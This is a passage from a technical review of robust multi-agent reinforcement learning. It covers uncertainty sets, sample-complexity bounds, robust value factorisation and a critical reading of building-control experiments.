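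Entropy and KL penalties also depend only on a player's own policy, so they keep zero-sum games easy to solve. They are the most convenient penalties for computation, but their robustness guarantees are the weakest or most ambiguous. Economists call the equilibria of entropy-regularised games quantal response equilibria and use them to model imperfect decision-making.

### Where the equivalence stops

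McMahan and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a known nominal game and an exact solution, none of which deep multi-agent training provides. When rewards are uncertain, the penalised return still equals the worst-case return, even for a badly trained policy, but the policies are no longer guaranteed to form an equilibrium. When transitions are uncertain, the penalty depends on a value function that a network only approximates. Derman and colleagues built a deep version of their single-agent method, but their convergence proof covers only the version that stores a separate value for every state and action.

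An equilibrium may also be a poor goal for a team. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both pass an obstacle on the left, 1 if both pass on the right, and nothing if they split. Both passing on the right is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. A small penalty does not change that, so a robust equilibrium can still have much lower nominal performance than the team could achieve.

The formulas also fail under partial observation, because they assume that all players see the state and then randomise independently. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent acts on its own history, and these histories can be related. If two robots receive the same signal, their actions in a given state are correlated, and the product $\pi_i\pi_{-i}^\top$ no longer describes their joint behaviour. A support function of the true joint distribution would still give the worst case, but no agent could compute that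 penalty from its own policy and history.

The equivalence does not cover ERNIE's penalty, because that penalty compares an agent's behaviour under different observations. It guards against false observations rather than the changed payoffs that norm penalties guard against. An agent that always takes the same action has an ERNIE penalty of zero and the largest possible norm penalty. An agent that goes left 79% of the time in one state and right 79% of the time in an almost identical state has a moderate norm penalty and a large ERNIE penalty.

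MIR3 is closer to the equivalence, because mutual information is an average KL divergence from the agent's usual behaviour, $p(a)$. If $p(a)$ stayed fixed, the penalty would be equivalent to guarding against a set of reward changes in which an action's reward can fall by up to $\lambda\log(\pi(a\mid h)/p(a))$. With $\lambda = 5\times10^{-4}$, the value that worked for MADDPG in StarCraft, the reward for an action that an agent usually takes 10% of the time and now always takes could fall by about 0.001 per step. Protection against such a small change cannot explain why MIR3's teams withstood a traitor.

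## Training against a set of possible environments

The norm penalty for uncertain dynamics makes agents prepare partly for environments that cannot exist. A distributionally robust Markov game avoids this by allowing only valid probability distributions. It starts from a nominal model of the dynamics, usually the simulator, and gives each agent an uncertainty set of other models close to the nominal one. Each agent then maximises its worst return across the environments in its set.

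### Defining the set

In a given state and under a given joint action, the nominal model assigns a probability $p(s')$ to each possible next state $s'$. Agent $i$'s uncertainty set contains every distribution $q$ whose divergence from $p$ is at most the radius $\rho_i$. The three usual divergences are total variation (TV), KL and chi-square:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p(s')|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_{s'} q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s'}\frac{(q(s')-p(s'))^2}{p(s')}$$

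The TV distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn $p$ into $q$. With a radius of 0.2, an adversary can move 20% of the probability from good next states to the worst one, even if the nominal model never leads there. The KL and chi-square divergences rule out moving probability to such a state, because they are infinite whenever $q$ gives probability to a state that has zero probability under $p$.

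The standard set is rectangular in the stricter sense, so the adversary chooses separately at every step, in every state and for every joint action. Agent $i$'s worst-case value at step $h$ is then

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\pi_h(s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \min_{q}\sum_{s'} q(s')\,V_{i,h+1}(s')\Big]$$

where $q$ ranges over the agent's set for that state and joint action. The minimum is called the robust backup. For TV, computing it does not require a search over distributions, because it equals

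$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'} p(s')\min\{V(s'),\alpha\} - \rho_i\,(\alpha - V_{\min})\Big\}$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state and the single number $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and highest values.

### A worst case worked out by hand

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a small game. Two agents share a reward, and each chooses 0 or 1. Their choices lead to a high state worth 1, a medium state worth 0.6 or a trap worth 0. If both choose 1, the risky option, they reach the high state with probability 0.9 and the trap with probability 0.1. If both choose 0, the safe option, they reach the high state with probability 0.6 and the medium state with probability 0.4. Mismatched choices are worse than both options. In the nominal environment,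 the risky option is worth 0.90 and the safe one $0.6 + 0.4\times0.6 = 0.84$.

With a TV radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the high state to the trap. The risky option then reaches the high state with probability 0.7 and is worth 0.70. The safe option reaches the high, medium and trap states with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and is worth 0.64. The formula gives the same value for the safe option at $\alpha = 1$, since $0.6 + 0.24 - 0.2 = 0.64$.

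So a robust team should still take the risky option. The adversary can send either option to the trap, so it lowers the value of both equally, and the risky option remains better up to a radius of 0.75. If the adversary may not use states that the nominal model excludes, it can move the safe option only from the high state to the medium one. The safe option is then worth 0.76 and is better at any radius above 0.1.

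| Uncertainty set, radius 0.2 | Risky option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal environment) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| TV, any next state allowed | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| TV, only nominally possible next states | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| KL | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Chi-square | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The table shows that the choice of divergence can determine what a robust team does. It does not identify the most cautious divergence, because a radius of 0.2 means something different for each one.

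Farhat and colleagues trained agents on this game with a KL radius of 0.25 and compared them with ordinarily trained agents. The ordinary agents did better when the test environment was close to the nominal one, but their worst-case return fell much faster as the test radius grew. If the robust team always plays safe, it loses 0.06 in nominal return. The researchers report a similar pattern for TV. This matches the calculation above only if the safe option cannot lead to the trap or the radius is very large. A version with different payoffs for the two agents gave similar results. All these games last two steps and have four states.

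### What a robust equilibrium guarantees

A robust Nash equilibrium is a robust equilibrium in which the agents randomise independently. A robust coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) adds a mediator, which draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part. No agent can raise its worst-case return by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust CCE, but a CCE is much easier to compute.

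Ordinary equilibria can be very sensitive to small changes in the model. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fisherman and an authority that tries to prevent illegal fishing. One parameter of the model is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. In the first city's Nash equilibrium, the fisherman loses the licence after 100 punishments, while in the second city's the fisherman is never punished. A robust equilibrium gives consistent results in both cities.

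If the real dynamics lie in an agent's uncertainty set and everyone follows the equilibrium, that agent's expected return is at least its robust value. This guarantee does not cover dynamics outside the set. Each agent prepares for its own worst environment, as in the robust zero-sum games described earlier. These environments can differ between agents, although teammates with the same reward and the same set share one. The real environment need not be any agent's worst case, so an agent may still be able to gain by deviating in it.

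The guarantee assumes that the other agents follow their policies, but a total-variation (TV) set allows for some random malfunctions. If a teammate malfunctions with probability at most $\rho_i$ at each step, the probabilities of the next state shift by at most $\rho_i$, which the set covers if nothing else has changed. The set does not cover the effect of the wrong action on the immediate reward, or a teammate that an attacker controls at every step.

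### How many samples it takes

Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall proved in 2011 that robust equilibria exist in discounted games, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020) brought the idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning. It models the uncertainty as an extra player, nature, that picks the worst rewards and dynamics for each agent. Its Q-learning algorithm converges to a robust Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. In experiments on cooperative and competitive tasks, the paper's method outperformed several baselines that ignore uncertainty.

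Later work studies how many samples learning requires, which a convergence proof alone does not establish. Most of it assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns one next state for any queried state and joint action. The aim is to find, with high probability, an approximate equilibrium in which no agent can raise its worst-case return by more than $\varepsilon$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the game lasts $H$ steps.

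The algorithm of Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, DR-NVI, queries every combination of state and joint action equally often and estimates the nominal model from the results. It then works backwards from the last step, computing robust backups and solving a matrix game in each state. With TV sets, it finds a robust Nash equilibrium or CCE with a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad D = \min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{\rho_{\min}}\Big\}$$

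apart from logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of actions available to agent $i$, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest radius of any agent. An earlier bound grew with $S^4$ and with the cube of the number of joint actions.

A larger radius reduces the number of samples needed. A TV adversary can move a fraction $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state whatever the agents do, so each robust backup multiplies the gap between the best and worst continuations by at most $1-\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, this gap never exceeds 5, however long the game lasts. Later events therefore affect the robust values less, which makes the robust problem easier to learn.

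### The curse of multiagency

The product $\prod_i A_i$ is the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million, and DR-NVI must try all of them in every state. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem known as the curse of multiagency. DR-NVI's sample count is otherwise close to optimal. The known lower bound for data collected in this way has the same form, but with the largest $A_i$ (5 in this example) in place of the product.

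In ordinary Markov games, algorithms that learn a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) avoid the curse of multiagency. An agent can try an action repeatedly while the others act as they normally would, then average the results to estimate that action's value. It therefore doesn't need to evaluate each joint action separately.

Worst-case values, however, depend on when the averaging is done. In an example from Wang, the other agents' choices produce two equally likely joint actions. One always leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and the TV radius is 0.5. The robust backups are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. But averaging the transitions first gives each state a probability of 0.5, and the adversary can then move all the probability to the worse state, so the robust backup is 0.

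Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by changing the uncertainty set. They average the nominal transitions over the other agents' actions under their current policies, then put a TV ball around that average to form what they call a fictitious uncertainty set. Agent $i$ then needs only one distribution for each of its own actions in each state.

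Their algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, also works backwards. At each step it runs many rounds in which it samples next states for each agent's own actions while the others follow their current policies. It estimates the robust value of each action and makes the better actions more likely. It finds a robust CCE with a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{S H^6 D \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}$$

For the ten agents, the sum is 50. Shi, Gai and colleagues caution that this count is not directly comparable with earlier ones, because their method solves a different problem. Their paper is purely theoretical, and the higher powers of $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ add substantially to the count.

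At the same radius, the new set is also at least as pessimistic. The standard adversary has a separate budget for each joint action, and in Wang's example one of these budgets has no effect because its joint action already leads to the worst state. The new adversary can pool its budget across joint actions and use it where it does the most harm.

The researchers defend their set with evidence from behavioural economics that people facing unpredictable opponents first work out an expected outcome and then allow for risk. This may be a good reason to use the set to model human players, but it is a weaker reason to use it for robots, because a heavier load changes the result of each joint action regardless of how people think about risk.

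Another approach is to weaken the adversary. In a contamination set, which Jiao and Li used in 2024, the adversary picks the next state with probability $\theta$, and otherwise the state is drawn from the nominal model. The robust backup is $1-\theta$ times the average next-state value under the nominal model plus $\theta$ times the lowest next-state value. Single samples are enough to estimate this, and the number needed grows with $\sum_i A_i$ and with only $1/\varepsilon^2$.

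### Removing the joint actions without changing the set

In November 2026, Wang showed that the standard TV set does not require sampling every joint action. The algorithm again works backwards, and at each state it repeats the following round:

1. Each agent draws an action from its current mixed strategy.
2. The simulator returns a batch of $n$ next states for that one joint action.
3. Each agent computes the robust backup of this batch, using its own radius and its own estimates of future value.
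4. Each agent adjusts the probability of the action it took according to the payoff.

The mixture of the strategies from all rounds is an approximate robust CCE. The algorithm needs a batch of next states because a single one cannot give an unbiased estimate of a robust backup. With $n$ next states in the batch, the average error of the estimate is at most the gap between the best and worst future values divided by $2\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of states in the game. All the agents share one batch, and the algorithm never needs an accurate model of any particular joint action.

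The number of samples is proportional to

$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where $A_*$ is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than DR-NVI's requirement when $\prod_i A_i / A_*$ exceeds $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$. In a ten-step game with five actions per agent, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that happens with seven or more agents.

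With ten such agents, 100 states and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in Wang's theorem still require about $5\times10^{14}$ simulated transitions to produce a policy within 1 of equilibrium in a game whose returns range from 0 to 10. The result also assumes known rewards, applies to CCEs but not Nash equilibria, and comes without experiments.

### Learning without a simulator

A team that learns online plays one episode after another in the nominal environment and sees only the states it reaches, so it cannot choose where each sample starts. Theorists measure its progress by robust regret, which is the sum over $K$ episodes of the most that any agent could have gained in worst-case return by deviating. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, this potential gain, averaged over episodes, shrinks to zero.

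Farhat and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible with TV uncertainty sets. In their example, the agents start in a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step. At the first step, the adversary can push them with probability $\rho$ into a bad state, which gives no reward until they find one secret joint action. The agents never leave the good state in training, so they cannot learn how to escape the bad one, and their regret grows in proportion to $K$.

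To rule out such cases, the researchers assume that each agent has failure states that give zero reward and that it can never leave. The worst outcome the adversary can choose then has a known value of 0, so the agents do not need to explore it. This assumption fits a crashed drone better than it fits a traffic jam, because the jam eventually clears.

The MORNAVI algorithm estimates the dynamics from past episodes, computes robust values and adds a bonus for joint actions that the team has rarely tried. It then plays an equilibrium for these optimistic values and repeats the process with the new data. Under the failure-state assumption, its sample requirement is about the same as DR-NVI's and includes the same factor of $\prod_i A_i$.

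A KL set needs no failure states because its adversary cannot use next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. But the bound for KL contains a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for a ten-step game. The researchers say the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability can replace this factor.

Farhat and colleagues also suggested that dependence on the number of joint actions might be inevitable, because agents must know the whole model to find its worst case. Wang's later result shows that a CCE can be learned without this dependence when a simulator is available. The earlier paper's lower bound, of order $\sqrt{K\prod_i A_i}$, applies to robust Nash equilibria learned online. Wang notes that exponential growth is expected for these equilibria even without uncertainty.

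### Larger state spaces

All these sample counts grow with the number of states, so they are of little use when states are continuous. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) replaces the list of states with $d$ known features for each agent. It assumes that, for every policy of the other agents, an agent's expected rewards and nominal transitions are linear in its own features. With fictitious TV sets and a simulator, a number of samples proportional to $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ is enough to find a robust CCE, even with infinitely many states, although the factor $H^9$ is a billion for a ten-step game.

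Gai and Shi also study online learning and obtain regret proportional to $dA_*H^2\sqrt K$. Their agents collect data from both the nominal environment and perturbed environments inside the uncertainty set. This removes the blind spot that makes online learning fail in Farhat and colleagues' example, but someone has to provide the perturbed environments. Their work is theoretical. An earlier online method by Zheng and Lin uses features of the joint action, so $d$ can grow exponentially with the number of agents. It also needs an assumption about the lowest possible value.

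*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) allows more general functions, such as neural networks. Its algorithm, RoMEX-$\phi$, learns one function for the values and another for the quantities that act as $\alpha$ does in the TV formula. This lets it estimate worst cases from nominal data alone. It covers TV, KL and chi-square sets, but any next state that can occur in an environment in the set must also be possible in the nominal environment. For TV sets, this again requires an extra assumption.

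The regret of RoMEX-$\phi$ grows with $\sqrt K$ and a coefficient that measures how far accuracy on past data carries over to new situations. The bound does not include the number of states or joint actions. But the lower bound of Farhat and colleagues still holds for Nash equilibria, so in the hardest games the coefficient or the complexity of the function class must grow with the number of joint actions.

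In experiments on a game with TV uncertainty, RoMEX-$\phi$ withstood changes in the dynamics much better than its non-robust counterpart. It was also competitive with an exact robust method that stores a separate value for every state.

The table compares the main results for TV sets, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Data | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
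| DR-NVI, Shi and colleagues | Simulator | Standard | Nash or CCE | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MORNAVI, Farhat and colleagues | Online | Standard, with failure states | Nash or CCE | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Robust-Q-FTRL, Shi and colleagues | Simulator | Fictitious | CCE | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Linear features, Gai and Shi | Simulator | Fictitious | CCE | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ |
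| Shared batches, Wang | Simulator | Standard | CCE | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ |

Every count in the table grows with the length of the game, so the counts are uninformative for tasks that never end, such as running a power grid. For such tasks, Roch and Wang (2026) study robust Markov games in which agents maximise their average reward per step.

The methods in the table also assume that every agent sees the full state, and a CCE needs a mediator or shared randomness to coordinate the agents' actions. In a team of robots, each robot may see only part of its surroundings, and the team may have no mediator or shared randomness.

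## Worst-case value learning for teams that act separately

Teammates with the same reward and the same uncertainty set share one worst-case environment, so in principle they all prepare for it. Value factorisation can lead them to prepare for different environments, because the one that is worst for an agent's part of the team's value may not be worst for the team's value as a whole. In February 2026, Qu and colleagues showed that agents who each guard against their own worst case may together miss the team's best robust action. They proposed a way to train VDN, QMIX and QTRAN that is meant to prevent this.

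Their setting is a Dec-POMDP with uncertain dynamics, in which the agents' observations taken together must reveal the full state. For every joint history and joint action, an adversary picks the distribution of the next joint history from an uncertainty set. The robust joint value of an action is

$$Q^{rob}_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \min_{P} Q^{P}_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$$

where $Q^P_{tot}$ is the value of taking that action in environment $P$ and acting optimally afterwards.

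### When each agent prepares for a different worst case

In the counterexample, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the environment is either A or B. The table shows what each joint action is worth to the team.

| Joint action | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

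The team should choose (1, 1) or (2, 2), which both guarantee 0.7. In each environment the team's value is a sum of individual values, as VDN requires:

| | Environment A | Environment B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If each agent judges an action by the lower of its values in the two environments, as a single robust agent would, agent 1 picks action 2 and agent 2 picks action 1, which together guarantee only 0.6. Agent 1 has compared the value of its first action in environment A with the value of its second action in environment B, and no single environment produces both values.

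These individual worst cases are not well defined, because the agents receive only a team reward and training cannot determine how to split the team value between them. In environment B, for example, we can add 0.2 to both of agent 1's values and subtract 0.2 from both of agent 2's without changing any team value. Agent 1's lower values then become 0 and 0.3, and agent 2's become 0.3 and 0.4, so the agents choose (2, 2), which is one of the best robust actions.

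### One worst environment for the whole team

Qu and colleagues therefore apply the greedy-action condition, IGM, to the robust joint value. The resulting condition, DrIGM (distributionally robust IGM), requires that the agents' separately chosen best actions together maximise the team's worst-case value. To meet it, they find the joint action with the highest worst-case value, then take every agent's values from the one environment that is worst for that action.

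The construction does not work as printed, as the counterexample itself shows. The action (1, 1) is worth 0.7 in both environments, so either environment counts as its worst case. The agents choose (2, 1) if they use the values from environment A and (1, 2) if they use those from B, and neither is a best robust action. The paper reports that its remedy succeeds here, but it gets this result by taking one agent's values from A and the other's from B, contrary to its own definition. The proof assumes that every action that is best in the chosen environment is also best in the worst case. This is false in general, since (2, 1) is best in environment A but guarantees only 0.6.

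The argument holds if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses separately for each joint history and joint action. One environment is then the worst for every joint history and joint action. Its values are the robust values, so if they satisfy IGM, agents that act greedily on them also act robustly. The set containing only A and B is not rectangular, because the adversary cannot combine A's response to (1, 2) with B's response to (2, 1).

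Allowing that combination creates a different problem. The worst environment now has the values 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which cannot be written as sums of individual values, although the values in A and in B can. If VDN samples the four joint actions equally often, its best fit assigns 0.7 to (2, 1) and 0.6 to each of the two best joint actions, so it picks (2, 1), the same mistake as before. QMIX cannot represent these values either, because each agent's better action depends on what the other does. QTRAN can represent them, once something breaks the tie between the two best joint actions.

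A second theorem in the paper says that VDN, QMIX and QTRAN satisfy DrIGM if every environment in the uncertainty set fits the method's structure. The example shows how demanding this condition is for a rectangular set. Qu and colleagues note that only the worst environment needs to fit, and they give a case where this helps. The four joint actions have nominal values of 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5, which no sum of per-agent values can reproduce, but in the worst environment they are all worth 0.4, which a sum can reproduce. However, a team that sees four equal values has no reason to pick the action worth 1.0 in the nominal environment, so it could lose up to 0.6 in nominal value.

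### The training targets

The algorithms use either a total-variation (TV) ball of radius $\rho$ or a contamination set, in which an adversary picks the next state with probability $\rho$. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) took the contamination set from robust statistics and noted that it lies inside the TV ball of the same radius. Worst-case values over the TV ball are therefore at least as pessimistic, although the paper concludes the opposite.

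Both targets assume a fail state whose value is zero, like the failure states in Farhat and colleagues' online method. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) makes a weaker assumption, that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. Under either assumption, the value of the adversary's worst choice is known.

For contamination, the value estimate moves towards

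$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}'$ is made up of each agent's own greedy action at the next step. For TV, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta - \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\eta - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}'),\, 0\}\big]\Big\}$$

This is the TV formula from the sample-complexity theory with the lowest value set to zero and $\eta$ in place of $\alpha$.

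Training then goes as follows:

1. Each agent acts greedily on its own recurrent network, with some random exploration, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. For a batch of stored steps, each agent's target network, an older copy that changes only occasionally, picks that agent's best next action.
3. The algorithm computes $Q_{tot}$ from the individual values in the usual way for VDN or QMIX, or with a separate joint network for QTRAN.
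4. For TV, an extra network takes a gradient step towards the best $\eta$ for each state and joint action.
5. The algorithm computes $y$ and takes a gradient step that brings $Q_{tot}$ closer to it.

QTRAN also has two consistency losses. One trains the sum of the individual values, plus a correction that depends on the joint history, to equal the joint value at the greedy action. The other penalises the network when this corrected sum underestimates the joint value of any other action.

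The method needs only the nominal environment and trains no adversary. For contamination, the change to existing code is a single factor of $1-\rho$.

### Contamination shortens the horizon

That factor has a simple interpretation. Let $V(s')$ be the robust value of the next state. Under contamination, the worst expected value is

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \rho \min_{s} V(s)$$

With a zero-value fail state, the second term is zero, and the discounted next-state value is $\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Robust training with contamination is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with the discount factor reduced from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\rho)$.

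The result also holds without a fail state. The second term is then the same for every state and action, so it shifts all values equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) states this equivalence for single agents.

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is a common measure of how far ahead an agent looks. The table shows how contamination shortens it. The last column uses the discount from the building experiments, about 0.997, which Qu and colleagues chose to give an effective horizon of one day in five-minute steps.

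| Radius $\rho$ | Horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Horizon in the building experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 steps | 288 steps (24 hours) |
| 0.01 | 50 steps | 74 steps (6.2 hours) |
| 0.05 | 17 steps | 19 steps (94 minutes) |
| 0.1 | 9 steps | 10 steps (48 minutes) |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 5 steps (25 minutes) |

The horizon can never exceed $1/\rho$, whatever the original discount. Suppose cooling a room in advance lowers reward by 1 now and raises it by 1.5 twenty steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the later gain is worth 1.23 now, so cooling early is worthwhile. With $\rho = 0.1$ the gain is worth only 0.15, and the robust team waits until the room is hot.

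Contamination makes a team discount future rewards more heavily, but it doesn't make the team avoid risk. Suppose one joint action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 4 with equal probability, while another always leads to a state worth 6.5, and both give the same immediate reward. With $\rho = 0.2$, contamination multiplies the expected values of 7 and 6.5 by 0.8, giving 5.6 and 5.2, so the team still prefers the gamble. A TV adversary moves 20% of the probability from the best outcome to the fail state. The gamble is then worth $0.3\times10 + 0.5\times4 = 5$ and the certain option is still worth 5.2, so the team chooses the certain option.

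*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* proves the general form of this result. When the lowest value is zero, using a total variation (TV) uncertainty set is equivalent to using a smaller discount factor and taking a worst case over next states that the nominal model can reach. If the next state is almost certain, only the smaller discount factor remains, and the two sets give nearly the same target.

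The experiments compare the robust methods with ordinary training at the original discount and with one other robust method, but not with ordinary training at a smaller discount. For contamination, the robust method is the same algorithm as ordinary training at a smaller discount, so any reported gain comes from changing the discount. For TV, the missing comparison would show how much the adversary's choice among next states adds.

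A smaller discount factor can still be a legitimate defence, since plans for the distant future depend most on the model being right. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same smaller discount factor for single agents and notes that the original one still applies when testing the policy. Anyone who already tunes the discount factor for performance in changed environments is therefore doing contamination-robust training, even if they don't call it that.

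### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 3 of Qu and colleagues states that if the test environment lies in the uncertainty set, then

$$Q^{rob}_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \le Q^{P_{test}}_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$$

The proof takes one line, because the minimum over a set is never more than the value at any member. But the right-hand side is the optimal value in the test environment, which a team would get by taking action $\mathbf{a}$ and then following the best policy for that environment. The deployed team follows a policy trained for the worst case. That policy does not appear in the inequality, so the inequality holds however badly the policy performs.

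One more step covers the deployed policy. Let $\pi$ choose the best robust joint action at every history. Then the robust value $V^{rob}$ satisfies

$$V^{rob}(\mathbf{h}) = r(s,\pi(\mathbf{h})) + \gamma \min_{P}\mathbb{E}_P\big[V^{rob}(\mathbf{h}')\big]$$

The worst-case value of $\pi$ satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution under rectangularity. The worst-case return of $\pi$ is therefore $V^{rob}$, and its return in every environment in the set is at least $V^{rob}$.

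The argument requires exact values and requires DrIGM to hold, so that the agents' separate choices together form $\pi$. If a trained network's values differ from the robust target by at most $\varepsilon$ at every history, the guarantee weakens by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $288\varepsilon$ in the building experiments.

The test environment must also lie in the uncertainty set. A TV radius limits how much probability moves, but not how far. If the next temperature is nearly deterministic and the same room warms slightly faster in another climate, the two next-temperature distributions barely overlap and their TV distance is close to 1. The theory therefore guarantees little about a move from Tucson to New York, and the experimental results have to be judged without it.

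### Controlling the temperature of buildings

The main experiments use a building simulator from SustainGym, a collection of energy-control tasks. Each agent sets the heating or cooling of one zone. It observes its own zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from sunlight and occupants, but not the other zones' temperatures. The reward penalises energy use and distance from the target temperatures. Each episode lasts one day.

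Qu and colleagues trained the robust and ordinary teams only on Tucson's hot, dry climate, then tested them in Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle and New York, in order of increasing difference from Tucson. They report that the robust methods did better than both ordinary training and the other robust baseline in all five cities. They chose $\rho$ using results from Tampa and Honolulu, so only El Paso, Seattle and New York are fully independent tests.

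Two further tests used days 400 to 600 of the data instead of days 1 to 200. Scores are normalised so that a return of 0, the highest possible, becomes 1 and a return of −9,000 becomes 0. The figures are means over five training runs, with standard errors. The first table is for Tucson in the later period.

| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
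| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.040 | 0.499 ± 0.022 | 0.508 ± 0.048 |
| Robust, TV | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.006 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.869 ± 0.013 | 0.911 ± 0.005 | 0.825 ± 0.028 |

The normalisation makes the gains look small. For VDN, the rise from 0.877 to 0.898 corresponds to a 17% fall in the total penalty, from 1,107 to 918. Still, among the six comparisons with ordinary training, only the gain for QMIX with TV exceeds twice its standard error, and VDN with contamination scored slightly lower than ordinary VDN.

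The second table combines both shifts, with teams trained in Tucson and tested in New York in the later period.

| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Robust, TV | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

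Here every robust method has a higher mean than its ordinary counterpart. The paper's text reports improvements of 10–40%, but those in the table range from 4% to 42%, and the percentages depend on where the normalisation sets zero. VDN gained the most, by 0.187 with TV and 0.111 with contamination. With five runs, the gains for QMIX and QTRAN could be due to chance. TV scored higher than contamination in all six comparisons across the two tables, which suggests that the choice among next states may help beyond the effect of the smaller discount.

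The simulator violates the fail-state assumption because its rewards are never positive, which makes a state worth zero the best possible state instead of the worst. Suppose the next state is worth −4 or −10 with equal probability, no state is worth less than −10, and $\rho = 0.2$. The true TV worst case is −8.2, below the nominal expectation of −7. The formula in the target gives −6.2, which is more optimistic than the nominal expectation.

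If the values are exact, this error shifts every action's value by the same amount and does not change the policy, but the learned values are no longer lower bounds. The paper's stated range for $\eta$ also starts at zero. If the values are negative, enforcing that range would turn the TV target into the ordinary one and remove the robustness. The network that supplies $\eta$ ends in an unrestricted linear layer, so $\eta$ can probably go below zero in practice. Adding a constant to the rewards would avoid the problem.

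### GroupDR, the robust baseline

The other robust method in the tables comes from *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025), where it assigns chutes to package destinations in simulations of Amazon's sorting centres. Each destination is an agent that requests chutes. When no chute is free, packages go round again, which wastes capacity. Arrival patterns also change with the season.

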